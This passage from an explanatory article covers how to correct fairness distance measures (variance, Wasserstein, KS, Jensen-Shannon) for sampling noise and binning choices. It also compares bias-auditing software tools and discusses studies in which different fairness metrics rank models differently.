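Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. The squared standard error of each group's measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured variance between groups therefore averages 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points, although the true variance is 0. Analysts can correct for this by estimating the squared standard error for each group and subtracting the average from the measured variance.

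Margins of error need a further correction. Analysts often calculate them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the people already in the data and so adds a second round of chance differences to the first. In the simulations with equal performance, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 trials, even when Lum and colleagues subtracted the first round of noise. When they subtracted both rounds, the intervals contained it in over 99% of trials. When performance really did differ, the intervals contained the true value in 10% to 15% of trials with no correction, 60% to 68% with one and 93% to 95% with both.

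The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. A classifier trained on the Adult census data had different true-positive rates across racial groups and age groups, the smallest of which had 0.1% of the test data. These disparities looked certain because the uncorrected intervals excluded 0, but the corrected intervals included 0.

This work concerns a single rate for each of many groups, so it doesn't directly correct W1 or KS. But the same algebra works for the energy distance, which adds up the squared gaps between two CDFs. At each cut-off,

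average squared gap in the samples = [F(t) − G(t)]² + F(t)(1 − F(t))/n + G(t)(1 − G(t))/m

An analyst can estimate the last two terms from the samples and subtract them, which makes the energy distance correct on average. W1 has no equally simple correction, because its excess depends on the unknown true gap at each cut-off.

The usual remedy for W1 is to shuffle the group labels. The analyst pools the two samples, assigns people to groups at random, computes W1, and repeats this many times. The average shows how large W1 tends to be by chance, and

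corrected W1 = observed W1 − average W1 after shuffling

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction with 999 shuffles. The benchmark tests how well language models generate random numbers, but the calculation is the same for two groups' scores.

Groups A and B are small enough to check all 70 ways of dividing their eight scores into two groups of four. W1 averages 0.16 over these divisions, so the corrected W1 is 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11. No division gives a W1 below the observed 0.05, so these scores are no evidence of a difference between the groups. A negative distance looks odd in a report, and analysts may want to replace it with 0, as Lum and colleagues do for the variance, but that makes the estimate slightly too high on average again.

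Subtracting the shuffled average can also overcorrect. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1, with 50 people sampled from each. The true W1 is 0.5, and the estimate is already correct on average because the groups don't overlap. The shuffled average is still about 0.062, so subtracting it lowers the estimate to about 0.44. The correction is right when there is no bias but too large when the bias is obvious, so it is best to report the observed W1 and the shuffled average separately.

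Abaskohi and colleagues also divide the corrected W1 by the standard deviation of the shuffled values. This gives a z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias. For scores spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, a W1 of 0.05 has a z-score of about 16 with 5,000 people per group and about 180 with 500,000.

The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes using Wald tests, which compare an estimate with its standard error, for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. This helps avoid the common mistake of treating a small group's inconclusive result as proof that the model is fair. In a standard KS test at the 5% level, for example, KS has to reach 0.28 for a significant result with 50 people in each group, but only about 0.027 with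 5,000. A real gap of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected in the smaller samples.

### How fast the estimates improve

Han and colleagues analysed how quickly the errors in their two measures shrink as the number of people, N, grows. The mean squared error is of order 1/N for the area between the CDFs (W1) and N^(−4/5) for the area between the density curves (twice TV). The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) for W1 and N^(−2/5) for the area between the densities. Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many people for W1 and about 316 times as many for the area between the densities.

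The difference arises because the share of a sample at or below each score estimates the CDF directly, whereas estimating a density requires smoothing. Heavy smoothing hides real features, while light smoothing leaves chance clusters that look like real features. The slower rate assumes that the densities are smooth, so it doesn't apply to scores with atoms.

They also tested the two areas and the mutual information between score and group on simulated scores. Mutual information equals JS when the groups are the same size. W1 had the smallest relative error at every sample size and mutual information had the largest.

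*Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances* (Basu and Chanda, 2025) gives a method for estimating these distances without storing every score. The method sorts incoming scores into buckets of equal width and keeps a limited number of counts. With n scores, the error is of order n^(−1/2) for W1 and n^(−1/3) for TV, ignoring logarithmic factors, so cutting the TV error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many scores. These guarantees require fairly smooth distributions in which no single score has positive probability.

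They used the W1 version to audit two models trained on US census data, comparing the predictions for men and women. The data covered 416,625 people, about half men and half women, and arrived in ten streams. One model was a linear regression that predicted income, with buckets 10 units wide. The other was a logistic regression that predicted whether income was above $40,000, with buckets 0.01 wide. The relative error fell below 10% with 12,500 buckets for the first model and 750 for the second. Probabilities would fill only 100 buckets of width 0.01, so the second audit probably used log-odds.

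The audit shows that a company could monitor W1 without keeping every prediction, which would suit a system like FairCanary. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because Basu and Chanda compared them with the distance between bucketed versions of the same data. That comparison leaves out the errors from bucketing and sampling. They also don't report W1 itself, so the audit doesn't show how differently the models treated men and women.

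### Bins can decide the value of JS

In a sample of finely graded scores, hardly anyone in one group has exactly the same score as anyone in the other. JS is therefore close to 1 bit for any model unless analysts first bin or smooth the scores.

The choice of bins can affect the result more than the scores do. Group A's scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and group B's are each 0.05 lower. The table shows the results when an analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, each including its lower edge. To compute W1, the analyst replaces each score with the midpoint of its bin.

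| Number of bins | JS | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bins | 1 bit | 1 | 0.05 |

With ten bins, 0.15 and 0.2 fall in different bins, as do the values in every other matching pair, so JS takes its maximum value. With four bins, the values in each pair share a bin, so JS is 0. JS is also 0 with ten bins if each bin includes its upper edge instead of its lower one, because 0.15 and 0.2 then share a bin.

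Binning also distorts W1, but as with rounding, the error is at most the width of a bin. Analysts can avoid the problem because W1 and KS don't need bins.

More data allow finer bins, but finer bins add noise. If the groups have the same distribution and there are K bins with enough people in each, then

average JS ≈ 0.18 × (K − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) bits

With ten bins, that is about 0.065 bits for two samples of 50 and 0.00065 bits for two samples of 5,000. Using 100 bins for the larger samples raises the latter figure to about 0.007 bits. An alarm set at a fixed number of bits could therefore go off because someone changed the number of bins.

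Smoothing replaces the choice of bins with a choice of bandwidth, which controls how far each score is spread. Abaskohi and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each sample and compare the curves at 512 points. For A and B, a very small bandwidth would give a JS close to 1 bit, and a very large one would give almost 0. Anyone who reports JS should therefore state the bins or bandwidth and ideally show how much the result changes under other reasonable choices.

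### What the software calculates

Tools that offer the same distance may apply it to different data. SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's service for detecting bias, offers several measures, including JS, KS and Lp norms (which combine the differences between the groups' shares for each outcome). Amazon's documentation page *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)* describes JS as a comparison of the groups' labels, such as whether past applicants got a loan. For predictions, Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* lists mainly differences and ratios of rates, along with an index of inequality. It does not list JS, KS or Lp norms.

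Clarify's JS uses natural logarithms, so its upper limit is about 0.69 instead of 1. JS can look deceptively small for yes-or-no labels. If 60% of one group and 50% of another got loans, the difference is 10 percentage points but JS is only 0.005. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but Amazon doesn't plan to add features.

AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, has an optimal transport metric that compares true labels with predictions inside each group. A perfect classifier therefore gets 0 for both groups, even if it accepts 60% of one and 40% of the other, which would give a W1 of 0.2 between the two groups' predictions. This makes the metric bias-preserving. An analyst who chose the tool because it uses the Wasserstein distance could easily mistake its result for the distance between the groups' predictions.

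The fair-scoring package compares the two groups' scores with W1 and returns both the total bias and its split into positive and negative bias. It can also compare calibration curves and ROC curves.

When Lum and colleagues reviewed software tools in 2022, few helped with sampling error. Fairlearn summarised many groups by their highest and lowest values, and LinkedIn's toolkit LiFT used indices of inequality, but neither gave a margin of error for these summaries. Analysts can add label shuffling themselves in a few lines of code.

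Research on fair regression still relies on KS. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines demographic parity as holding when the largest gap between the groups' CDFs is 0. The choice between KS and W1 matters only when the gap is not 0. The paper's method converts each person's initial prediction to a rank within their own group, then gives people of equal rank the same final prediction. The ranks come from estimated CDFs, so they will be noisy for a small group, and some gap is likely to remain when the model scores new people.

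### Does the choice of measure change the verdict?

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested two face-recognition models on a public photo collection to quantify how often measures conflict. The study compared accuracy, false-positive rates and false-negative rates across four groups. For each pair of measures, it averaged the differences in the groups' values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the differences in their ranks. This index is 0 when the measures agree. It ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

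This is weak evidence. The groups are based on the first letter of people's names, and the index leaves out the Wasserstein distance. In the published example, all three measures rank the groups in the same order, from A (best) to D (worst). Yet applying the index formula as written to those figures gives 0.91, because a group with high accuracy and few errors ranks high on one measure and low on the others. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers the index to 0.02. This makes it likely that the main results have the same flaw, but doesn't prove it, because the example uses a different cut-off. The example's figures are also inconsistent, since a group with error rates of 5% and 3% can't have an accuracy of 90%.

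*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer reversal. It uses published results for five face-recognition algorithms to compare women with men within each of four racial groups. Among white people, the first algorithm recognised 76.67% of women and 86.22% of men, and the fifth recognised 95.78% of women and 98.78% of men. By the difference in error rates, the first algorithm is the most biased of the five and the fifth is the least. By the ratio of error rates, the fifth is the most biased and the first is the least, because the fifth makes so few errors that a gap of 3 percentage points makes its error rate for women more than three times its rate for men.

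Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose a third measure, the number of people a statistical test would need to detect the difference. A larger number means less bias, and this measure ranks the fourth algorithm first. The rankings diverge less for Indian faces, where the difference and the required sample size agree on all five algorithms and the ratio only swaps the bottom two. The comparison treats the published rates as exact, so some of the closer rankings could be due to chance.

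Unlike those two studies, Han and colleagues compare measures of whole score distributions. Their results for men and women on ACS-Employment, a US census dataset, show how the preferred model can change with the measure. The table compares the version trained with a mean-difference penalty to the adversarial version.

| | Mean-difference penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold gap | 1.02% | 1.15% |
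| Mean difference | 0.39% | 0.82% |
| W1 | 3.30% | 0.97% |
| Area between densities | 22.40% | 3.67% |

The penalised model looks slightly better by the threshold gap and the mean difference, but those results varied so much over ten runs that the two models are effectively tied on both measures. The adversarial model is clearly better by W1 and the area between the densities. The choice of measure matters in practice because the penalised model was more accurate, at 81.57% against 77.71%, so a developer who looked only at the mean difference would have no reason to consider the adversarial model.

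KS, W1 and JS can also rank the same models differently. Abaskohi and colleagues asked 20 language models to produce random values from known distributions, and compared 100 outputs per task with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution. On tasks that described the distribution in code, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-super ranked first by KS, passing the test on 40% of tasks, and first by the z-score for W1, but fourth from last by JS. Part of this disagreement may come from how the study combined results across tasks, since the KS score counts passes while the JS score is an average that a few very bad results can raise. The smoothing needed for JS could also contribute, especially on tasks where a model kept repeating a few values.
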